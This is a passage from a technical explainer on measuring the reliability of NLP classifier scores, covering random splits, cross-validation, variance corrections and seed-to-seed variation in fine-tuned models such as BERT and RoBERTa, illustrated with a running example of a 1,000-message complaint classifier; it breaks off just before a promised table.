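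They then retrained and tested all six taggers on twenty random splits of the same proportions. Because they ran twenty tests for each pair of taggers, they used the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.0025. Most differences between neighbours in the ranking remained significant, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, ranked just below it, was significant on only one of the twenty splits. On the fixed split, the Stanford tagger had scored 97.35 per cent and LAPOS 97.22 per cent, on almost 130,000 words.

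The strict threshold accounts for part of that, since the Stanford tagger trailed on only two of the twenty splits. It is probably slightly better on these articles. But on a re-annotated version of much of the same text, it led very slightly on the fixed split and trailed on fourteen of the twenty random ones. A later paper by Szymański and Gorman (2020) replaced the yes-or-no test with estimates of how likely one tagger is to beat another, or to be practically equal to it, using cross-validation on several datasets.

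A more recent example comes from named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. In *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) trained the recognisers of three widely used software libraries on ten random splits of OntoNotes, a collection of 3,637 documents from several genres.

| Library | Lowest F1 | Average F1 | Highest F1 | Standard deviation |
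|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 87.98 | 90.77 | 92.19 | 1.17 |
| SparkNLP | 89.60 | 90.04 | 90.41 | 0.20 |
| Stanza | 87.77 | 88.34 | 89.09 | 0.37 |

On one of the ten splits, spaCy scored at least 1.6 points less than SparkNLP, and on another at least 1.8 points more. A researcher with a single split could have reported either difference as a clear result. The spaCy recogniser fine-tunes a relative of BERT, and each new split also meant a new training run, so some of the variation in its scores may come from chance in training rather than the split.

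These experiments show that scores change when the data are split again, but not that random splits are unreliable for new texts of the same kind. Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested this on 19 languages with models that divide words into meaningful parts. They set some of the words aside as new data and split the rest at random into training and evaluation sets, three times for each new sample. When the new words were also drawn at random, all four types of model had about the same average F1 on them as on the evaluation sets. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argue that random splits are too easy, but they are concerned with new samples that differ from the original collection.

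### Where to cut 1,000 texts

The 80/20 split is a convention, and authors who use it seldom give a reason. Rony and Patman (2024) fine-tuned BERT to assign occupation codes to job advertisements. In *Standard Occupation Classifier*, they call the 80/20 split conventional wisdom without citing a source, and say they chose 90/10 instead because they had little labelled data. But for one of the code systems, they list 7,871 training and 1,929 test items, which is almost exactly 80/20.

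A larger test set measures accuracy more precisely but leaves fewer texts to learn from. The best compromise therefore depends on how quickly the classifier improves with more data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the complaint classifier makes a quarter more mistakes whenever its training set is halved, and that it has 94 per cent accuracy with 800 training messages. If the group finally retrains on all 1,000 messages and releases that classifier, its accuracy will be about 94.4 per cent. The test score misses this figure both because the tested classifier had fewer training messages and because the test set is small:

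| Test share (per cent) | Training texts | Expected accuracy (per cent) | Shortfall from training on fewer texts (points) | Standard error (points) | Both combined (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 94.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 800 | 94.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 700 | 93.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 93.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two before it. Under these assumptions, test splits of 20, 30 and 50 per cent estimate the accuracy of the released classifier almost equally well, and a 10 per cent split is clearly worse. If the group releases the tested classifier without retraining it, its real accuracy is a full point lower with a 50/50 split than with an 80/20 split. If accuracy rose faster with extra training data, the best test set would be smaller.

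The case for a larger test set is stronger for recall. A 10 per cent test split holds only 20 complaints, and finding 18 of them gives a Wilson interval of 70 to 97 per cent. A 30 per cent split holds 60, and the same recall of 90 per cent gives an interval of 80 to 95 per cent. If complaints are rare, 1,000 texts are not enough for both training and testing, whatever the split ratio.

### Cross-validation, step by step

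The group can avoid much of this compromise by letting every message serve in both roles, at different times. In k-fold cross-validation with k = 5, it proceeds as follows:

1. Shuffle the 1,000 messages and divide them into five parts, or folds, of 200. Stratifying the folds, so that each has 40 complaints, costs nothing.
2. Train a classifier on four folds and score it on the fifth.
3. Do this five times, starting training afresh each time, so that each fold is the test set once.
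4. Average the five scores.

If the five classifiers label 188, 184, 191, 186 and 190 messages correctly, their average accuracy is 939/1,000, or 93.9 per cent. Each message is used to test a classifier that was not trained on it. This average estimates the accuracy of classifiers trained on 800 messages. With k = 10, each classifier would be trained on 900 messages, which is closer to the full dataset, but this requires ten training runs instead of five.

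Most researchers choose five or ten folds. Moss, Leslie and Rayson (2018), in *Using J-K-fold Cross Validation to Reduce Variance When Tuning NLP Models*, trace the habit to a 1995 study by Kohavi, whose examples may have little in common with modern language tasks. They also show that the result still depends on how the data are shuffled. They drew 1,000 reviews from a set of 50,000 IMDB film reviews, half positive and half negative, and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to tell the two apart. They then divided the same 1,000 reviews in 1,000 different ways. Estimates from single splits varied most, but even with five-fold cross-validation, the estimated accuracy of the tuned model had a standard deviation of 0.70 points. Many papers of the time were claiming improvements of less than 1 point.

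Repeated cross-validation reshuffles the texts, reruns the whole procedure and averages the results. For a fixed dataset, averaging J repetitions divides the variance from shuffling by J. Ten repetitions should therefore reduce a standard deviation of 0.70 points to 0.70/√10 ≈ 0.22, and Moss and colleagues measured 0.23. They also found that extra computing time is better used for repetitions than for more folds. With twenty training runs per setting, the standard deviation was 0.48 points for one round of 20-fold cross-validation, 0.40 for two rounds of 10-fold and 0.37 for four rounds of 5-fold. However, repetition reduces only the variation from shuffling. If the 1,000 reviews are an unusually easy sample of film reviews, the average will be too high however many repetitions it includes.

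Cross-validation can also be used to choose settings, and that choice is unstable too. Moss and colleagues tuned the share of word features available to the forest at one time, trying values from 0.01 to 0.5. The value selected by five-fold cross-validation ranged from 0.03 to 0.4 depending on the shuffle, and the resulting classifiers ranged from about 71 to 73.5 per cent accuracy on the 49,000 other reviews.

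If the same folds both choose the setting and supply the final score, the test texts have taken part in the choice. Nested cross-validation prevents this by placing one cross-validation inside another:

1. Put the first of the five outer folds aside as the test set.
2. Divide the remaining 800 messages into five inner folds of 160. For each candidate setting, train on 640 messages and score on 160, five times over.
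3. Take the setting with the best average, train on all 800 messages with it, and score the result on the 200 messages in the outer fold.
4. Do the same for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

With ten candidate settings, nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds takes 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 training runs. Using a single validation set inside each outer training set reduces this to 5 × (10 + 1) = 55. Eve and colleagues treat either version as a legitimate part of the training procedure, provided that all tuning data, including the texts used to decide when to stop training, come from the outer training set. Tuning may well select a different setting for each outer fold, so the average score describes the procedure of tuning and then training rather than any single setting.

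### Why the scores are not independent

Many researchers divide the standard deviation of their scores by the square root of the number of scores and report the result as a standard error. This is correct for independent scores, but scores from splits of the same dataset are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share 600 of their 800 messages, and the messages that test one classifier help to train the other four. With repeated random splits, the same message can also appear in several test sets. A dataset that happens to be easy raises all the scores together.

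Let σ² be the variance of one score over new datasets and ρ the correlation between the scores of two splits of the same dataset. The average of J scores then has the variance

σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J )

and however many splits the group adds, the variance never falls below ρσ². The spread of the scores does not reveal this floor. Whatever moves all of them together leaves the differences between them unchanged, so s² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). A group could see five nearly identical fold scores and still have an average that is several points too high.

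The group would need to know ρ to calculate the real variance from s², but one dataset does not provide it. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the correlation.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple assumption for repeated random splits. They suppose that a score depends on which texts are in the test set but only on how many are in the training set. Under that assumption ρ equals the test share of the dataset, n_test/(n_test + n_train). Dividing the variance of the average by σ²(1 − ρ) and putting in this value gives the corrected estimate:

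variance of the average ≈ ( 1/J + n_test/n_train ) × s²

With ten 80/20 splits, the bracket is 1/10 + 200/800 = 0.35, compared with 0.10 in the naive formula. The corrected standard error is therefore √3.5 ≈ 1.9 times the naive one. With 100 splits it is 5.1 times as large, because the naive standard error keeps shrinking towards zero while the corrected one levels off at half of s.

Suppose the complaint group's ten splits average 93.8 per cent with s = 1.8 points. The naive standard error is 0.57 points and the corrected one is 1.06. Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 2.26, so the corrected 95 per cent interval is 91.4 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 92.5 to 95.1 for the naive one. The corrected interval is still narrower than the one from a single test set, which ran from 89.8 to 96.5.

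Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by drawing 500 datasets of 300 examples from a letter-recognition collection of 20,000. They set the tests to produce false alarms 10 per cent of the time, but the uncorrected test produced them far more often. With the usual ratio of nine training examples to one test example, the corrected test produced false alarms at about the intended rate or slightly less often, and using more than 15 splits did little to help it detect real differences. They acknowledge that the correlation the correction assumes can be too high or too low in a particular case.

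The correction widens the uncertainty in the earlier experiments. For the 1,000 splits of the 200 tweets, the naive standard error of the average precision is 0.004, while the corrected one is 0.14 × √(1/1,000 + 60/140) ≈ 0.09. Because all 1,000 splits reuse the same 200 tweets, the procedure's average precision on new tweets could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.87. The average is still a much better guess than the one published score.

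Vajjala and Balasubramaniam compared their three libraries with a t-test that treats the ten splits as independent, and found spaCy and SparkNLP both significantly better than Stanza. SparkNLP's result remains significant when the standard error is corrected for an 80/20 split. Its lead of 1.7 points would be about five corrected standard errors even if its scores always rose when Stanza's fell, which would make the difference between them as variable as possible. Under the same assumption, spaCy's lead of 2.4 points would be only 2.7 corrected standard errors, because its scores varied much more.

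### Which accuracy cross-validation estimates

A cross-validated score comes from several classifiers, and usually the group releases none of them and instead trains a final one on all 1,000 messages. Bates and colleagues showed that cross-validation does not quite measure the accuracy of such a final model. For linear regression fitted by least squares, they proved that it tracks the average error of models fitted to other datasets from the same population more closely than the error of the model fitted to the dataset in hand. Their proof does not cover neural networks, but there is no obvious reason to expect a network to behave better.

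The difference matters mainly to a company that will install the final classifier. It is harmless if classifiers from different training sets are all about equally accurate. But if some of them fail badly, the final classifier may be one of them even when the average accuracy is good, and the company can find out only by testing it on texts kept out of its training.

Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals from cross-validation can contain the true error much less often than intended, because the folds are not independent. Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but its inner loop estimates the variance of the score rather than choosing settings.

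### How much repeated splitting gains

The old rule of thumb was to use five splits at 80/20, so that each text would be in the test set about once. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, five splits bring the variance to within a factor of two of the lowest value that more splits could achieve. Eve and colleagues tested whether more splits are worth the computing time and found that neural networks benefit from more of them than the assumption implies.

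From each of several large datasets, the researchers drew a small study set of the size often available in practice. They split it repeatedly into training and test parts. They scored every trained model on its test part and also on a very large set of other examples, which gave its true performance almost exactly. The difference between the two scores is the error due to the limited test set. They then measured how many times larger a single test set would have to be to make this error as small as it was after averaging over K splits. They call this multiple the sample gain. A gain of 5 means that splitting repeatedly worked as well as having five times as many test examples.

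In simulated regression problems with 1,000 training examples, 200 splits gave a gain of about 5 for two stable methods, ridge regression and a type of decision-tree ensemble. The gain was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that draws random features for every fit. The real data were images of tissue samples and Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and Qwen3-0.6B, a 2025 language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on the reviews. They stopped at 20 splits on the real data, where the largest gain was about 11. In every setting, the gain was still rising after five splits.

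The difference between methods comes from how similar their mistakes are. If two classifiers trained on different splits get the same messages wrong, testing a message twice adds nothing. If they fail on different messages, the second test is partly new information. Eve and colleagues measure this with a quantity called redundancy, written ω, which is the correlation between the two classifiers' mistakes on shared test texts multiplied by the test share. The gain is then roughly

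K / ( 1 + (K − 1) × ω )

With a 20 per cent test set and identical mistakes, ω is 0.2 and 20 splits give a gain of 20/4.8 ≈ 4.2, close to the 4.1 and 4.3 that the two stable methods reached after 20 splits. If the correlation between mistakes is 0.3, ω is 0.06 and the gain is about 9.3. A group can estimate ω after three to five splits, without any extra labels, and stop early if ω is high. Across 36 combinations of network, training size and metric on the tissue images, the rank correlation between early redundancy and the eventual gain was −0.90.

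A gain of 10 refers only to the noise from the limited test sets. It leaves out how much the true accuracy differs between training sets, so it is not equivalent to having 10,000 labelled texts instead of 1,000. Retraining many times on one fixed split, which is common with neural networks because it is simple to organise, does not give the same benefit. It averages out the mistakes that change from run to run, but if the 200 test messages are unusually easy, they remain so in every run.

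Repeated splitting also changed which model looked better. With 3,000 training reviews from Yelp, BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, yet a single split put XLM-RoBERTa ahead in about 70 to 85 per cent of trials. XLM-RoBERTa usually won by a little, but occasionally it failed to learn the task and scored very badly. Enlarging the single test set did not help, because the failures occurred in training. With 20 splits, the average included enough of these failures to rank BERT first in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent for one split, but this is still only slightly better than chance. Eve and colleagues also found that a significance test within one round of cross-validation detected such differences far less often than the averages ranked the models correctly.

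## What happens when the same model is trained again

XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn to rate Yelp reviews, whatever the size of the test set. To see how much training alone changes a score, researchers use the same training and test texts in every run and change only the random seed. The complaint group could do the same by retraining on its 800 messages with another seed and scoring the new classifier on the same 200.

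### What the seed controls

In a network trained from scratch, such as an LSTM tagger, most of the weights start at random values. In fine-tuning, every run starts with the same pretrained weights, and only the new final layer, which turns the model's representation of a text into a score for each class, starts at random values. In BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models, that layer has 2,048 of the 340 million weights when there are two classes.

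The seed also determines the order of the training messages. The network updates its weights after each batch of 16 messages, so one pass through all 800, called an epoch, takes 50 updates. At each update, dropout switches off a new random selection of the network's units, often 10 per cent of them.

Small differences grow because each update starts from the result of the one before. If the first batch contains five complaints in one run but only one in another, the two networks adjust their weights slightly differently. Even if the second batch were identical, the networks would make different mistakes on it and adjust differently again. After a few hundred updates, their weights may be quite different.

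Training searches for weights that give a low error, and a neural network has many separate low points, called local minima. *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) explains that the random numbers largely determine which minimum a run reaches, and that some minima work better on new texts than others. One proposed reason is that some minima are flat, so the error stays low when the weights shift a little, while others are sharp, so it rises steeply. The best weights for new texts are never exactly the best weights for the training texts, and this mismatch increases the error on new texts more in a sharp minimum.

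### Why a fixed seed may not repeat a result

Fixing the seed makes the random numbers repeatable, but the arithmetic can still vary. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums among many parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the hardware, the software and the timing. These differences are tiny at first, but they can grow during training, as differences between seeds do.

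When Bouthillier and colleagues tried to vary one source of chance at a time, they found that the same seed gave different results on different GPU models and with different versions of PyTorch, the software library they used. They checked their code by running five seeds five times each. Some image networks gave identical results in repeated runs only after the team switched the GPU library to a deterministic mode, and one image task never did. Others can therefore repeat a result reported with "seed 42" only if they have matching hardware and software, and even an exact repetition would not show how the result varies with the seed.

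### LSTM taggers in 2017

Reimers and Gurevych reran two systems for named-entity recognition that were then among the best. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 of 91.21 for theirs and concluded that it was significantly better than the system of Lample and colleagues, at 90.94. The reruns, which changed only the seed, put the two in the opposite order:

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest F1 | Median F1 | Highest F1 | Standard deviation |
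|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

Each system's scores varied by about one F1 point across reruns, while the published lead of one system over the other was 0.27. None of the 86 reruns of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. Validation scores were little help in identifying the runs that did well on the test set. For the system of Lample and colleagues, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was only 0.23. The run with the best validation score reached 90.31 on the test set, and the run with the second best reached 91.00.

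To check that this was not limited to two systems, Reimers and Gurevych drew 1,830 random configurations of LSTM taggers for five tasks and trained each configuration twice. The median difference between the two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 points, depending on the task. On the most variable task, finding every mention of a person, place or other entity, about one pair of runs in twenty differed by more than 2.1 points. In the most extreme case, the same configuration scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with the other.

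### BERT runs that learned nothing

Pretraining did not reduce this variation for BERT-large on small datasets, even though almost all the weights start out the same in every run. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the model 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. They used one seed for the final layer's initial weights and another for the order of the training texts. They trained with every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 orders on each of the three smaller tasks, and every combination of 15 and 15 on the largest.

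On SST-2, which has 67,000 training sentences from film reviews, validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 points across runs. On RTE, which has 2,500 pairs of sentences, the standard deviation was 6.9 points. The task in RTE is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. RTE scores formed two clusters. In many runs the model learned the task reasonably well, while in others it ended up near 53 per cent, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

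The standard deviation on RTE still averaged 6.6 points when the initial weights were fixed and only the order of the training data changed, and 6.7 when the order was fixed and the weights changed. A failure seems to depend mostly on the particular combination of weights and order rather than on either seed alone.

Dodge and colleagues also report that the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task, but the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds will often look different too. After a Bonferroni correction for the number of possible pairs (300 among 25 seeds and 105 among 15), only two of the eight p-values stay below 0.05. The rankings are more convincing evidence that some initial weights are better than others. One set came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. If the rankings were pure luck, the chance of at least one set reaching the top three on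 all four tasks would be about 1 in 200.

### Why runs fail and what prevents it

BERT's developers had noticed the problem. On small datasets, they restarted training several times and kept the model with the best validation score. Researchers generally blamed either small datasets or "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned in pretraining. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) tested both explanations and rejected them.

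The failed models had become worse at predicting hidden words, the task on which BERT was pretrained. But the damage was mostly in the top 10 or so of the 24 layers, and successful models showed a milder form of it. The failed models had not learned the new task either. Their training loss, the error measure that training is meant to reduce, stayed near ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of one half. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failure to learn caused the forgetting, not the other way round.

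To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 training texts and used 25 seeds on each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many updates as on the full data, only one run failed across all three datasets. Training on small datasets had looked unstable because three epochs of a small dataset contain few updates. Accuracy was still lower than with the full data because the model had fewer texts to learn from.

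In the failed runs, the gradients, which tell the network how to change each weight, were close to zero in the lower layers. Those layers therefore hardly changed, while the top layers kept changing. Mosbach and colleagues traced this partly to Adam, the algorithm that computes the updates. Adam normally makes the first updates smaller, a feature called bias correction. At update t it multiplies the step size by

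√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. The original BERT recipe left this correction out, so its early steps were three to six times as large as Adam would normally take. Large early steps can push the network into a region from which it does not recover.

The remedy is to restore the correction, keep the learning rate low (0.00002) and train for 20 epochs instead of three. Over 25 seeds, it raised the averages and reduced the spread:

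| Task and measure | Average, original recipe | Standard deviation | Average, new recipe | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC, F1 | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation × 100 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. On RTE, the original recipe did worse on average than always giving the more common answer, and its standard deviation was fairly small because most of the runs had failed. Even with the new recipe, runs with almost the same training loss still differed in accuracy on the validation texts.

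With batches of 16, three epochs would give the complaint group only 150 updates, compared with 1,000 for 20 epochs. A failed run would probably label every message "negative" and score 80 per cent, which could look like a mediocre result if the group reported only accuracy. The group can detect this failure from the training loss, without looking at the test set. With 20 per cent complaints, a model that ignores the text can't get its loss below about 0.50, so a loss that stays near that value means the network has learned nothing.

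### Current models

Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in the smaller BERT-base, and the remedy has been public since 2020, but large differences between seeds still occur. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained two models with ten seeds each on tasks from GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE. They fine-tuned all of the weights, about 350 million, in RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT. For Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3.2 billion weights, they used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones, here about 2.3 million.

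The table shows average accuracy and its standard deviation for seven of the twelve tasks. (Bui and colleagues call the standard deviation "variance", but their formula takes a square root.) It also shows agreement, the percentage of texts that two runs classified the same way, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs.

| Task | RoBERTa accuracy | Standard deviation | Agreement | Llama accuracy | Standard deviation | Agreement |
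|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 89.4 | 0.09 | 96.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.6 | 0.55 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 0.27 | 98.3 |
| RTE in GLUE | 85.0 | 1.48 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 3.34 | 88.8 |
| RTE in SuperGLUE | 72.9 | 16.67 | 70.1 | 68.7 | 2.77 | 71.7 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 68.6 | 2.77 | 80.4 | 68.7 | 1.58 | 85.9 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 76.5 | 13.30 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 0.57 | 86.7 |
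| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.0 | 16.83 | 64.9 | 84.2 | 5.17 | 86.8 |

Scores on the large tasks are very stable. On QQP, the largest, RoBERTa's accuracy hardly changes between seeds, even though two runs give different answers to about one question pair in 23. Accuracy stays stable because the number of pairs that only the first run gets right is nearly the same as the number that only the second gets right. If two complaint classifiers agreed as often as the RoBERTa runs on SST-2, replacing one with the other would change the labels of about 3,200 messages in every 100,000, even if accuracy stayed the same.

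Small tasks tend to be less stable, but size explains only part of the difference. The correlation between training size and RoBERTa's standard deviation was −0.39, and MultiRC is unstable despite being fairly large. RTE is in both collections, and RoBERTa's standard deviation on it was 1.48 points in one and 16.67 in the other, so the training settings probably matter more here than the task. Failed runs would explain the larger figure well. If six runs scored 86 per cent and four scored 53, the average would be 72.8 and the standard deviation 16.2. Agreement would be about 72 per cent, close to the 70 that Bui and colleagues measured.

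Llama's scores varied less than RoBERTa's on ten of the twelve tasks. Bui and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits the variation because it trains few weights, and that Llama's architecture may also help. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since the two models also differ in size and pretraining. The steadier scores were not always higher. On CB, a small SuperGLUE task, Llama had about half of RoBERTa's standard deviation but averaged 73.9 per cent, compared with 94.6 per cent for RoBERTa.

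Bad runs can also occur when larger models are trained with LoRA. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used it to teach recent language models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set some of LoRA's initial weights and the order of the data. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on a Greek reasoning test. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. However, the task was not text classification, and the weak run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others. Three runs are also too few to show how common such failures are, since the Wilson interval for one failure in three is 6 to 79 per cent.

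*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent match to the small classification study. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of the model, with ten seeds on a single fixed 80/20 split. On one dataset, the classifier had to decide which of two arguments people found more convincing. Its average accuracy was 0.697, with a standard deviation of 0.139. Six runs scored between 0.77 and 0.85 and the other four between 0.52 and 0.59, which is close to guessing, so no run was near the average.

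An eleventh run, with seed 42, scored 0.595. Gong and colleagues used this run to compare RoBERTa with their own simpler model, a logistic regression on 55 hand-designed features, which scored 0.775. McNemar's test favoured the simpler model (p < 0.001). But RoBERTa would have scored higher with four of the ten other seeds, which a test on a single run cannot show. Gong and colleagues therefore also reported the ten-seed averages. They point out that they did not search for better settings, and they trained for only two epochs, fewer than BERT's usual three.

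On another of their datasets, one run labelled every test example negative, so its F1 was zero and its accuracy was 0.5075, the share of negatives in the test set. On a third dataset, accuracy varied little, at 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but recall ranged from 0.14 to 0.84. All ten classifiers were close to chance and differed mainly in how often they predicted "positive".

### The seed compared with other sources of chance

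Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation in the same experiments. They studied five tasks: SST-2 and RTE with BERT, two image tasks, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to immune system molecules. For each source, they trained 200 times while holding everything else fixed. To vary the data, they drew bootstrap training sets and took the test sets from the examples left out.

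Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and changing the order of the examples caused about as much as changing the weights. The separate variances do not add up to the total because the sources interact, as they did in BERT's failed runs.

Tuning also added variation. Bouthillier and colleagues ran 20 independent searches for good settings with each of three common search methods, with 200 trials per search. They kept all other random choices the same, but the searches still ended with settings that performed differently. On average, this caused about as much variance in performance as changing the initial weights. A group that tunes once and then varies only the seed therefore misses a source of variation that may be just as large.

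On the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling was close to the binomial standard error of a fixed classifier, which suggests that most of the data variation came from the small test sets rather than from the changing training sets. For the complaint classifier, whose standard error is 1.7 points, half the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 1.2 points between initialisations. This ratio depends on the size of the test set, because adding test texts shrinks the binomial part but does not remove real differences between the trained classifiers.

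Whether the seed matters more than the draw of the test texts also depends on training: when some runs fail, the seed can matter far more. Bouthillier and colleagues found that their scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which would not happen if a sizeable share of runs failed. In the experiments of Dodge and colleagues, RTE had 277 validation texts, which gives a binomial standard error of about 2.8 points at an accuracy of 70 per cent. This is well below the 6.9 points between seeds. For Gong and colleagues' argument pairs, the standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 13.9 points between seeds.

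Bouthillier and colleagues also compared ways of averaging over many runs. The most thorough was to draw new data, choose new seeds and repeat the search for settings every time, which took 1,070 hours for 100 repetitions. Tuning once and then training 100 times took 21 hours. If only the initial weights changed between those 100 runs, their average was at best about as precise as the average of two thorough repetitions. Changing the data and all the seeds together took no longer and gave a much more precise average on most tasks, in the best case as precise as the average of all 100 thorough repetitions.

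## What variation between seeds means and how many runs are enough

Suppose two training runs with the same setup but different seeds score 93 and 95 per cent on the same 200 messages. The second classifier may be better, or it may have been lucky with these messages. Only a real difference would carry over to new messages. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) found that in standard, fully trained networks, the difference between runs is almost all luck. If that holds for text classifiers, training only once does little harm.

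### Lucky seeds on fresh test data

Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then divided the test images into two halves to see whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other, as they should if some seeds produced better networks. The best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

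Results on pairs of images also look nearly independent. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2 per cent classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97 per cent of networks would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. A test score therefore behaves much like the number of heads in a series of separate coin tosses, one per image, each with its own odds. This model predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points between runs, and Jordan measured 0.149.

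Real differences in quality would add variance that independent tosses lack, because a better network makes fewer mistakes on all kinds of images at once. Jordan's estimator measures this excess:

true variance between runs = n/(n − 1) × ( variance of the test error between runs − (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n² )

Here vᵢ = eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), and eᵢ is the share of runs that get test item i wrong. For the 60,000 networks, the estimated true standard deviation is only 0.033 points.

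The excess is not guaranteed to be this small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that independence between questions holds for the random numbers a language model uses to sample its answers, but not for training seeds, since a single seed affects all of a model's answers. The estimator also needs many runs. If the complaint group trained ten classifiers and saw a standard deviation of 1.6 points where independent mistakes would give 1.2, the estimate of the true standard deviation would be about 1.0. But ten runs measure a standard deviation so roughly that 1.6 could easily arise by chance from a process whose real value is 1.2.

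### A formula for two classes

For a task with two classes, Jordan derived a formula that predicts the spread between runs from the error rate alone:

variance of the score between runs = err/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × true variance

When the true variance is negligible, this is err/(2n). The formula assumes that the runs, taken together, are calibrated. This means that if 30 per cent of runs label each message in a group as a complaint, then 30 per cent of the messages in that group are complaints, and the same holds for every other percentage.

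The factor of two follows from this assumption. Of the messages that a share q of runs label "positive", a share q are positive, and a share 1 − q of runs get those wrong. The other 1 − q are negative, and a share q of runs get those wrong. The error rate on these messages is therefore 2q(1 − q), twice the variance of one answer between runs, which is q(1 − q). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by grouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes in every possible way, and its predictions closely matched the measured spread (R² = 0.996).

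For the complaint classifier, with an error of 0.06 and 200 test messages, the formula gives √(0.06/400) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points. If the group trained ten equally good classifiers, it should expect the highest and lowest scores to differ by almost 4 points.

Two runs are enough to roughly check the calibration assumption, which implies that two runs disagree on as many texts as one run gets wrong. Fine-tuned language models do not always satisfy it. In the experiments of Bui and colleagues, RoBERTa was wrong on 8.0 per cent of the QQP question pairs, but two runs disagreed on only 4.4 per cent, probably because runs that start from the same pretrained weights share many of their mistakes. When disagreement is lower than the error rate, the formula overstates the noise. The group can then replace the error rate with the disagreement rate, since q(1 − q) is half the disagreement whether or not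 the runs are calibrated. If two complaint classifiers disagreed on 3 per cent of messages, the standard deviation would be 0.9 points instead of 1.2.

The formula also gives a quick check on published spreads. With the improved recipe of Mosbach and colleagues, BERT-large still had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on RTE. For RTE's 277 validation pairs, err/(2n) alone predicts 2.4, so most of the remaining spread may be noise from a small set of texts. For the argument pairs of Gong and colleagues, it predicts about 2 points, but the measured standard deviation was 13.9, so those classifiers really did differ.

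### When seeds make a real difference

Jordan tested the argument on text by fine-tuning both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table compares the results with those for images. The last column is the true variance as a share of the variance seen on the test set.

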